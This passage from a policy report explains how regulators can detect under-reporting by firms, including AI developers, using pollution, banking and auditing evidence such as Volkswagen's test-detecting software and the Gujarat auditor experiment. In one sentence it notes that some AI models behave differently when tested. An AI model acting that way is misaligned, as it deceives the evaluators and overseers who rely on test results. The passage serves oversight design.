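The customers' accounts may also be wrong. A customer that gave the agent too much access to its files has a reason to blame the developer, and two companies may define a "wrongful deletion" differently. The authority should therefore ask both sides the same closed questions about each event. It can then check whether the developer tends to leave out the events it has an interest in hiding. If the developer reported most of the small deletions but few of those large enough to trigger an investigation, poor record-keeping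 is a much less likely explanation.

The authority can also compare customers that use the same model, much as one can compare banks in a syndicate. If eleven banks report that a vendor's model misreads 3 to 5 percent of payslips and a twelfth reports 0.5 percent, the twelfth may be understating the problem, or it may have simpler payslips. The authority could remove that difference by sending all twelve the same set of test documents. Plosser and Santos mention that Britain's former financial regulator similarly compared banks' ratings of one hypothetical set of loans.

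### Figures just short of a limit

From 2006 to 2010, Chinese cities with automated monitoring could earn up to 20 points in an annual environmental assessment for their number of "blue-sky days", days when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. A city got no points if fewer than 30 percent of days qualified and all 20 if more than 85 percent did. Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. The cities reported their own readings, and their performance also affected local officials' promotion prospects.

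In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) tested daily air-pollution readings from 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. For each city, they compared the number of days just below the blue-sky limit with the number just above it. In 61 cities, days just below the limit were significantly more common for PM10, the small airborne particles that most often prevent a city from recording a blue-sky day. If every city had reported honestly, only five or six would have shown this pattern by chance.

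Cities can also improve their figures by really reducing pollution. When they were short of blue-sky days, some temporarily closed factories or required cleaner fuel. This can shift many days below the limit, but it should not make the number of days drop suddenly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 150 and a city aims for 140. Wind and traffic will push some days down to 130 and others up to 152, so the number of days should change gradually across the limit. If a city reports 40 days between 145 and 150 but only 12 between 150 and 155, it would have needed very precise control of its pollution to get those figures by cutting emissions.

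As a check, Ghanem and Zhang applied the same test to sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day qualified, and did not find the same evidence of manipulation. They tested measured concentrations instead of the index because the formula that converts concentrations into index values can create a break without any cheating. For sulphur dioxide, honestly reported readings would appear about three times as dense just above an index value of 100 as just below it. An official should also look at raw measurements before scores or ratings.

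The study's biggest weakness is that it had no independent readings, so the breaks are only indirect evidence. It would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole pattern without creating a break. A city could also lower its average without inventing any numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings a day, so officials could discard some of the dirtiest hours and blame the equipment.

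This test works poorly for California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because a developer can plan a training run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and stop there, whereas a city can't control the wind. Reports of many models just under the threshold may therefore all be accurate. Legislators could infer from such a cluster that the threshold is changing what developers build, or at least what they report, but an inspector would have to recalculate the total from the chip records to find a false figure.

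The test suits quantities that a firm can't control precisely, such as the number of people an AI failure affects. It is harder to run when reporting laws require nothing below the threshold, as is usual. Suppose firms must give full details of any failure affecting at least 1,000 people. The authority could also ask for a one-line entry for each failure affecting 500 to 999. If firms report 60 failures affecting 900 to 999 people and only 22 affecting 1,000 to 1,099, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Rounding is unlikely too, since a manager who guesses "about a thousand" would add to the second group.

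A total just under 1,000 may still reflect real effort to limit the number of customers affected. A firm with a live count could switch off the system when the count reached 950. The authority should want firms to do this, so it needs to know when each firm made its count. If a firm counted only weeks later, after its lawyers had read the law, such a total deserves a closer look.

### Behaviour when someone is measuring

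A report can mislead even when every number in it is accurate. Many American air monitors sample particles on only one day in six, because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. The EPA publishes the year's sampling dates in advance, so anyone who wants cleaner readings knows when to cut pollution.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and it vanished when recent air had been clean. The gap therefore appeared mainly when a county risked breaking the rules, which brings heavier regulation and can cost it federal highway money.

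Weather and weekend traffic are poor explanations for the gap, because nothing natural follows a six-day calendar and the EPA's dates fall on every day of the week. Zou also found no gap on the six-day schedule where nobody had a reason to cheat, either at sites that measured every day or at more than 800 sites measuring hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. After a monitor was retired from the EPA's network, the gap around it closed.

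The study's main weakness is that it can't show who was responsible, because the satellite passes once a day, in mid-morning, and measures the whole column of air above a wide area. Local governments may have been partly responsible. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely to start a public pollution warning, in which they ask people to drive less and save energy. But only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data seem to have been timed this way, so they probably explain just part of the gap.

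Some local governments may go further and stop measuring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors shut down more often when the local authority had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 American monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Hot, stagnant weather could perhaps cause both bad air and broken equipment, so a shutdown on a single alert day is weak evidence of manipulation, but repeated shutdowns on alert days are harder to explain this way.

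AI firms could respond to a predictable schedule in the same way. For example, a bank might have to report how carefully its loan officers review an AI model's recommendations, based on the first week of each quarter. If officers spent four minutes on each application that week and 20 seconds on each for the rest of the quarter, the report would be accurate for that week but nearly useless as a measure of their usual review.

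Fixing this is cheaper for AI than for air pollution. The EPA estimated in 1993 that sampling every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. A bank's software can record every review automatically, so the authority could require the bank to keep its logs for a year, and could choose the reporting dates afterwards. If the authority already has reports from announced weeks, it can compare them with the logs from other weeks. A difference may be innocent, for instance if loan applications are simpler at the start of a quarter, but the authority can compare reviews of similar applications.

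Missing logs deserve the same attention as closed monitors. The authority could ask each firm for the dates of all its logging failures and check whether they coincide with new model releases, surges in complaints or warnings from the firm's own engineers. NHTSA could do this with the outage history it requested from Tesla. If the outages fell mostly in months with many customer complaints about crashes, Tesla's explanation that a technical fault caused them would look weaker. But a faulty software update could cause both more crashes and more outages, so the regulator would still have to examine the cause of each.

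### From a suspicious pattern to a finding

None of these patterns proves that a particular firm lied. The bank studies, for example, show an average tendency among banks short of capital, and some of those banks may have reported honestly.

False alarms can also be common when most firms are honest. Suppose 20 of 200 firms understate their AI incidents, and a test flags 60 percent of them and 5 percent of the honest firms. It will flag 12 firms that understate and nine that don't. If the authority fined all 21, nearly half the fines would be unjust. The list would still help it decide where to send inspectors, because more than half the visits would go to firms that understate, compared with a tenth if it chose firms at random.

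Combining two tests reduces false alarms. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, about seven of the 20 understating firms will fail both, and probably no more than one honest firm. But if the authority acts only on double failures, it will miss the other 13 understating firms, so it should treat two failures as grounds for an urgent visit and one as grounds for a letter asking the firm to explain.

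Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an authority can't learn much from averages or from sudden changes in the distribution of reported figures at a limit. But even with only one developer, it can compare what the developer tells regulators with what it tells customers, check individual incidents against customers' records, and choose logs to inspect without notice.

Firms may adapt once they know the tests. A developer that expects officials to look for a cluster just below a limit can lower all its figures slightly, as a Chinese city could have done. An authority can reduce this risk by varying its tests and asking for figures that leave less room for judgement. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the banking evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets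 regardless of their risk. They also conclude that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant.

Simple measures miss important differences. A bank's leverage ratio treats a safe loan and a dangerous one alike, and a count of AI errors would treat a misspelled name and a wrongly refused mortgage as equal. A reasonable compromise is to collect simple counts from logs alongside the firm's own judgement of how serious the errors were. If the number of errors doubles while the number the firm calls serious stays at zero, an official can ask why the firm considers none of the additional errors serious.

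To run these tests, the authority has to design the form to collect the raw measurement behind each score, the date of each event and of the firm's count, entries below the threshold, and the names of the customers or suppliers involved. Most of the tests are impossible if firms send only quarterly totals.

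## Checking reports against data the firm does not control

A firm that understates every figure it reports by a tenth leaves few suspicious patterns in its data. To catch it, an authority needs a measurement that the firm neither made nor chose. Pollution control has the best examples, because satellites, road tests and air monitors can measure what companies and cities also report. Comparing the two sets of figures has often shown that the official ones were too low. Sometimes the counting method missed part of the pollution, and sometimes people tampered with the result. The authority has to find out which happened, because a better method does little to stop tampering.

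### Methane that the inventory missed

The EPA estimates how much methane escapes from the US oil and gas industry each year, largely by multiplying the number of valves, controllers and other devices by an average emission for each kind. Its estimate for 2015 was 8.1 million tonnes. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) instead used measurements of whole sites, mostly taken from downwind and with little or no warning to the operators. They estimated 13 million tonnes, 63 percent more. To check their method, they compared its results with aircraft measurements over nine production areas. The two totals differed by about 11 percent, which could be due to chance.

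Alvarez and colleagues attribute most of the gap to malfunctions. At any moment a few sites emit enormous amounts of methane, often through hatches and vents on storage tanks, and teams who measure components seldom measure these releases because it is difficult and dangerous. An aerial survey of about 8,000 sites found large plumes at roughly 4 percent of them, but did not detect the two kinds of source that contribute most to the EPA's total. Using newer average emissions for each component would not have narrowed the gap much, since an inventory that did so came within about 10 percent of the EPA's figure for production sites. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) reports that the emissions of every component in one Texas gas field added up to only two-thirds of the methane that other teams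 had measured at whole sites.

All of this could happen even if every operator were honest, but self-interest may still have played a part. Researchers need an operator's permission to measure components on its land. Operators with cleaner sites are probably more willing to give it, and workers may fix leaks when they know a team is coming. Physical measurements can therefore have nonresponse bias, as questionnaires can.

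Despite the outside evidence, the EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap between the official and measured figures to 70 percent, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*. Another study, *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities*, put average emissions over that decade at 14.8 million tonnes a year, compared with the EPA's 8.7 million.

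An AI developer could make the same honest mistake. Suppose its coding agent runs a million sessions a month, and the developer reviews 1,000 of them at random. It finds one wrongly deleted file per hundred sessions, so it reports 10,000 deletions for the month. But in one session in 10,000, the agent malfunctions and deletes 5,000 files. Those malfunctions add another 500,000 deletions, and a sample of 1,000 will miss all 100 of those sessions about nine times out of ten. The developer's figure is then about a fiftieth of the true one. Customers' complaints would reveal the problem much sooner than a larger sample.

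### Factories that estimate their own releases

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public register in which American factories report the toxic chemicals they release, depends heavily on companies' own estimates. In 2023 the EPA received readings from air monitors that it had required 20 industrial plants to install temporarily. The readings showed far higher emissions than the companies had estimated, according to Song (2025). By late 2025 the Trump administration had halted rules that would have required monitors at more than 130 plants.

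Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that companies had reported. Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law, which says that in many collections of numbers spanning a wide range, about 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent start with 9. Reports on lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow this pattern, so the researchers concluded that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

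The first-digit test costs almost nothing, but it can't distinguish a lie from a lazy guess, because a manager who rounds everything to 500 pounds also distorts the digits. It is more useful for tracking changes in the same reports over time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the test to lead reports from before and after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001, and found that accuracy had improved.

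Readings taken outside a plant are better evidence, though someone has to estimate the plant's emissions from them. Since 2018 the EPA has required refineries to measure benzene, which causes cancer, along their fences. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, compared the 2019 readings at three refineries with the emissions they had reported. It concluded that refineries had understated their benzene emissions by as much as 28-fold, according to Oil and Gas Watch. The 28-fold figure depends on a model of how benzene drifts, so it is less certain than the finding that refineries under-reported.

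Outside checks can also clear a company. Incorrect figures in the Toxics Release Inventory once made it seem to reporters at ProPublica that regulators had ignored flagrant and dangerous pollution.

### Volkswagen and the Chinese air monitors

Volkswagen is the clearest case of deliberate falsification, because investigators found the software responsible. It detected when a car was being tested for emissions and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

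Two kinds of official check missed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, as *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains. Carmakers had to test cars already on the road and send the EPA the results, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. The laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but the cars' software could recognise the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today (2015). A BMW diesel they tested met its targets, so the standard was achievable. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a recall would fix it.

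An authority that tests AI systems can be misled in the same way, because some models also behave differently when tested. It should compare the test results with records of ordinary use, preferably ones that customers hold.

In China, a change of instruments provided evidence that cities had falsified their pollution data. Ghanem and Zhang had found suspicious patterns in the cities' readings but had no independent readings to compare them with. Cities later switched to automated monitoring on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, cities had been leaving out about a quarter of their PM10, though some of the jump could have come from new instruments reading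 higher than old ones. The false figures probably also did harm. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little.

### Did the method fail, or did someone cheat?

There is usually no incriminating software to find, so an official has to check whether the gap between a firm's reports and outside data is larger where the truth would hurt the firm more. Economists checked banks' risk estimates this way.

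Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) tested this in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*. In July 2014 China halved the permitted concentration of sulphur dioxide in power plants' exhaust gases, from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, and cut it to 50 in heavily polluted and populous regions. Plants everywhere used automatic monitors in their chimneys and uploaded the readings. Karplus and colleagues compared these readings with satellite measurements around 35 plants that had few other power stations nearby.

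| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in the plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | Down 28 percent | Down 19 percent |
| Strict | 50 | Down 40 percent | None |

The study gives these changes on a logarithmic scale, where the 40 percent appears as 51. The satellite readings should fall less than the plants' own, because other sources also contribute to the sulphur dioxide above a plant. Among the most isolated plants in ordinary regions, the satellite and plant readings fell by almost the same amount. If the plants' readings in the strict regions were accurate, the satellites should have shown a clear drop there.

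Only about a fifth of the observations came from strict regions, so chance could hide a real decline there, but probably not one much above 17 percent. Pollution from neighbouring factories doesn't explain the result either, because their readings did not rise. Plants in the strict regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. Still, Karplus and colleagues do not claim to have proved falsification. A plant could have moved production to dirtier boilers without monitors and still uploaded accurate readings.

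In the strict regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100 to around 50 percent after the deadline, so many plants were openly reporting violations. They did so even though the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for breaking the limit, which gave plants that couldn't comply a good reason to lie.

The methane gap looks different because it is concentrated at sites where equipment has broken down, and the same kind of error appears across the industry. An official who finds a gap like that should first change the counting method, then investigate particular firms only if the gap remains.

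### Keeping the outside source independent

Officials in China still manipulated automated monitors. In some cities they sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private companies. It chose and paid them itself, and gave each one cities in several provinces so that they would not grow close to local officials.

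City governments found another way to influence pollution monitoring. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began giving other public contracts to the company that ran their monitors. The probability of a city doing so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After these contracts, reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed the same, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against polluters near the stations. By a rough calculation, the deals undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them.

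AI developers have similar ties to the companies that could check on them. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. An authority that relies on a cloud company's records should ask what other business that company does with the developer. It should also be able to punish the cloud company separately for false records, to deter it from protecting a customer.

### Outside data on AI

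No satellite can see an AI model at work, but other organisations hold records that an authority could compare with a firm's reports.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' bills and chip makers' sales | How much computing a developer bought, and when | What the developer did with it |
| Customers' filings | Which models they use, for which tasks, and some failures | Failures they never noticed, and the developer's internal use |
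| Vendors' filings | Customers that failed to report their own use | What those customers do with the model's answers |
| Public software registries | Which open models and agent tools exist, and how often people download them | Private tools, and whether anyone runs a downloaded one |
| Complaints and lawsuits from harmed people | Harm that the firm missed or left out | Harm whose victims don't know that AI was involved |
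| Whistleblowers | Internal documents, and events that never left the firm | How common such events are |
| Securities filings | Revenue, big computing contracts, and risks that the firm admits to investors | Individual systems and most incidents |

Computing records are the nearest thing to a physical measurement. The 30,000-chip cluster would reach California's threshold in about 96 days, after about 69 million chip-hours. A developer that has had only 20 million hours on such chips can't have crossed the threshold. A developer that has used 200 million may have crossed it, or may have spent the time answering customers' requests.

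An official can check whether the uses a developer reports add up to the total its suppliers billed. Say a developer reports that in one quarter it used 30 million chip-hours for training, 10 million for its own staff's use of its models and 45 million for customers, but its suppliers billed it for 100 million. Idle chips and failed runs might explain the missing 15 million, and if so the developer should have logs of them. The check works less well for a company such as Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. For such a company, electricity bills could give a rougher total.

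Comparing two sets of filings is cheaper. The EPA contacts a factory if the agency's national emissions inventory lists air releases of a chemical but the factory's toxic-release report lists none, or if the amounts differ widely. It makes a similar comparison for releases to water. An AI authority could compare filings from banks and their vendors. If a bank says it uses a vendor's model to screen loans, but the vendor reports no customers in lending, a phone call may settle which filing is wrong. The comparison finds nothing if both filings leave out the same use.

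Registries matter most for open-weight models, whose developers can't see what happens after a download. Matias and Zhang (2026), who call for incident reporting across the whole supply chain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. They cite a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of 177,000 such tools. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer. An official could use such data to learn that agents are spreading in a sector such as finance before any bank reports one. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same tool every night, while a company may download it once and install it on 5,000 machines.

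Firms write securities filings, like sales material, for people they want to impress, but the filings are more reliable because investors can sue a firm that misleads them. Anthropic's filings of October and November 2026, around its public share sale, gave officials such a source for one frontier developer. A developer that tells investors its models do most of its research, but tells the regulator that internal use is minor, should have to explain the difference. Developers that have not sold shares to the public usually publish much less.

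Whistleblowers and injured people can alert an authority to individual serious events, but their reports are bad for measuring trends because the number of complaints may double just because a newspaper published where to send them. An authority should record these reports separately and investigate each on its merits.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Some incidents are found only when someone has a reason to look. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly identified similar ones that nobody had discovered or disclosed. An authority can estimate how many more there are by checking how much two lists of incidents overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing some fish and then seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

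In an invented example, firms officially report 30 AI incidents in a year. Journalists and researchers compile their own list of 20, and 6 of these are also among the official reports. The official system therefore caught 6 of the outsiders' 20 incidents, or 30 percent. If it caught 30 percent of all incidents, there must have been about 100:

estimated total = official reports × outsiders' incidents ÷ incidents on both lists = 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

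The two lists contain 44 different incidents between them, so about 56 appear on neither.

This formula tends to overestimate the total when the lists are short. The usual correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 31 × 21 ÷ 7 − 1 = 92. Even that is very uncertain, because chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 46 and 138. If one of the six matches is a mistake, the corrected estimate rises from 92 to about 108. Both lists therefore need the date, the model and enough detail to show whether two entries describe the same event.

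The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents break this assumption, because a firm can hardly leave them out of its reports and journalists won't miss them. Suppose four of the six shared incidents were famous. Without those four, the official list has 26 incidents, the outsiders' list has 16, and they share only two. The simple formula then gives 208 ordinary incidents, or 212 in total with the famous ones, more than twice the first estimate. (With the small-sample correction, the total is 156.) The first estimate was too low because the famous incidents made the official system look better at catching ordinary ones than it was.

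The estimate will also be too low if journalists find incidents by reading the official reports, or if firms report only what has already been in the news, because both increase the overlap between the lists. If the lists cover different kinds of incident, the estimate will be too high. For example, an official list mostly of failures at banks and an outside list mostly of chatbot conversations will share few incidents, so the estimate will be far too high. The authority should therefore apply one definition of an incident to both lists and make separate estimates for well-known and obscure incidents. A third list, perhaps from insurers, would let statisticians test for some kinds of dependence between the lists.

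Even a perfect calculation covers only incidents that could have reached both lists. If an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer and no outsider could learn of it, the outside list cannot help estimate how many similar events there were. This is a serious limit for frontier developers, so an authority should state that its published estimate covers only incidents visible outside the firm.

The overlap can still show which firms to inspect. If outsiders found ten incidents at each of two developers, and one had reported six of its ten while the other had reported none, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The second developer may be hiding incidents or have no good way of noticing them, and either would justify an inspection.

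### Trade secrets, cost and users' privacy

Developers can object that computing records would reveal their plans to rivals, and customer lists are also commercially valuable. The authority can reduce the risk by collecting monthly totals instead of detailed logs, putting its staff under a duty of secrecy, and deleting the records once it has resolved any discrepancies. A single file showing every frontier developer's computing power would still attract foreign spies, so the authority should hold only the data its checks require.

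Cost is a weaker objection, because much of the evidence already exists. Karplus and colleagues used satellite data that NASA had already collected, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. The larger expense is staff time, at the authority and at honest firms that have to explain innocent differences. An authority can limit that time by checking a random sample of firms each year and ignoring small gaps.

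The most serious objection concerns users' privacy. AI companies hold people's medical questions, legal worries and business plans, and a government that wanted to find unreported misuse could demand to search them all. Most of the checks above don't need that access, because officials can compare chip-hours, request counts and complaint dates without reading any conversations. When a particular incident requires reading conversations, the authority can ask for the sessions involved, with names removed, and let the affected customer see what the firm hands over. But removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. Some misuse will also go undetected without a wider search, and governments should accept that gap in their figures. If police suspect a crime, they can ask a court for a named user's records, and a law on AI statistics should not give them an easier route.

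## Sending auditors and inspectors

When outside data contradict a firm's report, someone usually has to visit the firm to find out why. A government can send its own inspectors or make the firm hire a private auditor. Private auditors save the government money, but a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

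### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

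Many pollution auditors charged so little that they can't have been taking all the readings they reported. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) heard from auditors and factories that a report could cost as little as $200. Factories said they paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly $800.

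The researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat some of the measurements without warning, in what they called back-checks. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The Chinese cities' readings had clustered in the same way, but in Gujarat independent measurements showed that the cluster was false.

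The researchers then assigned about half of 473 factories, at random, to a reformed system that changed four things together:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at whatever price it could get | A central fund, at a fixed average of $900 |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineers, who repeated a random 20 percent |
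| What accuracy earned the auditor | Nothing | From the second year, $1,050 per audit for the more accurate half of auditors and as little as $700 for the rest |

Auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the pollution limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at factories under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

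Pollution at the factories with reformed audits also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the estimated fall is due to extreme readings from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same factories had a history of violations.

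Nobody can tell from this experiment how much each of the four changes contributed, because every reformed factory got all of them. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still skip the measurements or take a bribe if nobody back-checked his work, and back-checks would still leave him a reason to be lenient if he needed the factory to hire him again. Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped at the reformed factories, but not at the others, just when the bonus began, although something else may have changed at the same time. A government that copied only the cheapest of the four changes therefore couldn't count on the same results.

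The reform had no clear effect on whether factories submitted an audit, and roughly three in ten in each group did not. Auditors still made appointments, so a factory could run its filters on the day of the visit and switch them off afterwards.

A law that calls for "independent audits" of AI but lets each firm hire its own auditor would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An authority could instead pay auditors from a fee charged to every covered firm, assign them at random and repeat a fifth of their tests. Back-checking AI audits would be harder than back-checking pollution readings, because engineers agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide, while AI auditors may each use their own tests. The authority would have to give the auditor and the back-checker the same test cases and scoring rules. Otherwise it couldn't tell a lenient auditor from one who had used a different method.

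### Choosing which firms to visit

The same four economists ran a parallel experiment with the Gujarat regulator's own inspectors, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). It doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories and also assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's ordinary ones, because the regulator already had a good idea of which factories were worst and visited those most. The economists estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had little effect.

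Only random visits show how common violations are. Norway's environmental agency randomly assigned some firms to be inspected and others to audit themselves. Kjetil Telle found in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (2013) that inspectors uncovered more violations than the self-auditing firms reported. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have had about the same number of real violations. The difference therefore estimates how many violations firms overlook or leave out when they audit themselves, though it doesn't separate the two.

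An authority needs both targeted and random visits. Targeted visits find more violations, but they make violations look more common than they are. In the earlier example, 12 of the 21 firms that a test flagged were understating their AI incidents, so an official who visited only those firms might conclude that 57 percent of all firms understate them, when the true figure is 10 percent. A sensible plan would use most visits for suspicious firms, keep perhaps a quarter for firms chosen at random, and use only the random visits to estimate how common the problem is.

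### When two inspectors disagree about the same firm

Inspectors can be lenient too, even when no firm pays them. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, on a fixed schedule and using the same rating scale. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Because the schedule was fixed, this can't simply be because federal examiners were sent to worse banks.

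The banks themselves reported worse loans when federal examiners were in charge, which suggests that firms admit more when they expect closer scrutiny. The federal examiners seem to have had some reason to be stricter, because more banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy than federal examiners did, and to some extent they had fewer resources. An authority therefore can't prevent leniency just by banning inspectors from joining the firms they inspect. It also has to compare inspectors with each other, for example by rotating them and sending a second one to repeat some visits.

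New York City shows what can happen when an authority inspects AI without such checks. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have each tool independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

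Few employers seem to publish the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for them from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 95 percent of employers with no audit to be found may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding a tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has no tool. Requiring employers to file a return even when they have nothing to declare, like the monthly statements that NHTSA dropped, would remove most of this doubt.

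New York City relied largely on complaints to enforce its law on automated hiring tools. It received only two in two years, probably because few candidates know when software has rejected them. When auditors from the State Comptroller's office made 12 test calls about hiring tools, the city routed only three correctly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

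Some of the 17 may be lawful, since the auditors called them only potential violations. Still, a difference this large between two reviews of the same companies has more to do with the reviewers than with the companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors found that the city had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit, according to a press release reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Inspectors are most useful in those cases, because an official with a web browser can see that a document is missing but can't find a hidden tool. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

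### Closer looks at British finance and American insurance

The survey of UK financial firms showed that most rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about AI, but not what happens when a firm tries to check them. The FCA learned more by dealing directly with about 140 firms during 2025. It reported that firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own risk rules, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). A firm with this problem may truthfully tick a box saying that it reviews its suppliers. In a meeting, a supervisor can ask to see the last review and check whether it relies only on the supplier's marketing material.

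Even thorough supervision of individual firms misses risks that they share. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review considered the risk from many firms depending on the same AI to be the most important change to watch, and this risk falls outside supervision of single firms. If 50 banks use one vendor's model, an inspector could visit all 50 and record that each bank handles its vendor well without anyone examining the model. Inspecting the vendor once would be cheaper and more useful, but a financial regulator can do so only if the law extends its powers to such suppliers. The FCA plans to review the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months of the Mills report, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

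The FCA watches a few firms much more closely in its AI Live Testing programme. In 2025 it planned two groups of about 5 to 10 firms and a public evaluation after roughly 12 months. The programme can show in far more detail than a questionnaire how a bank tests a model before relying on it, and where those tests fail. But the firms applied to take part, so the results have the same weakness as a voluntary survey and probably make the industry's testing look better than it is.

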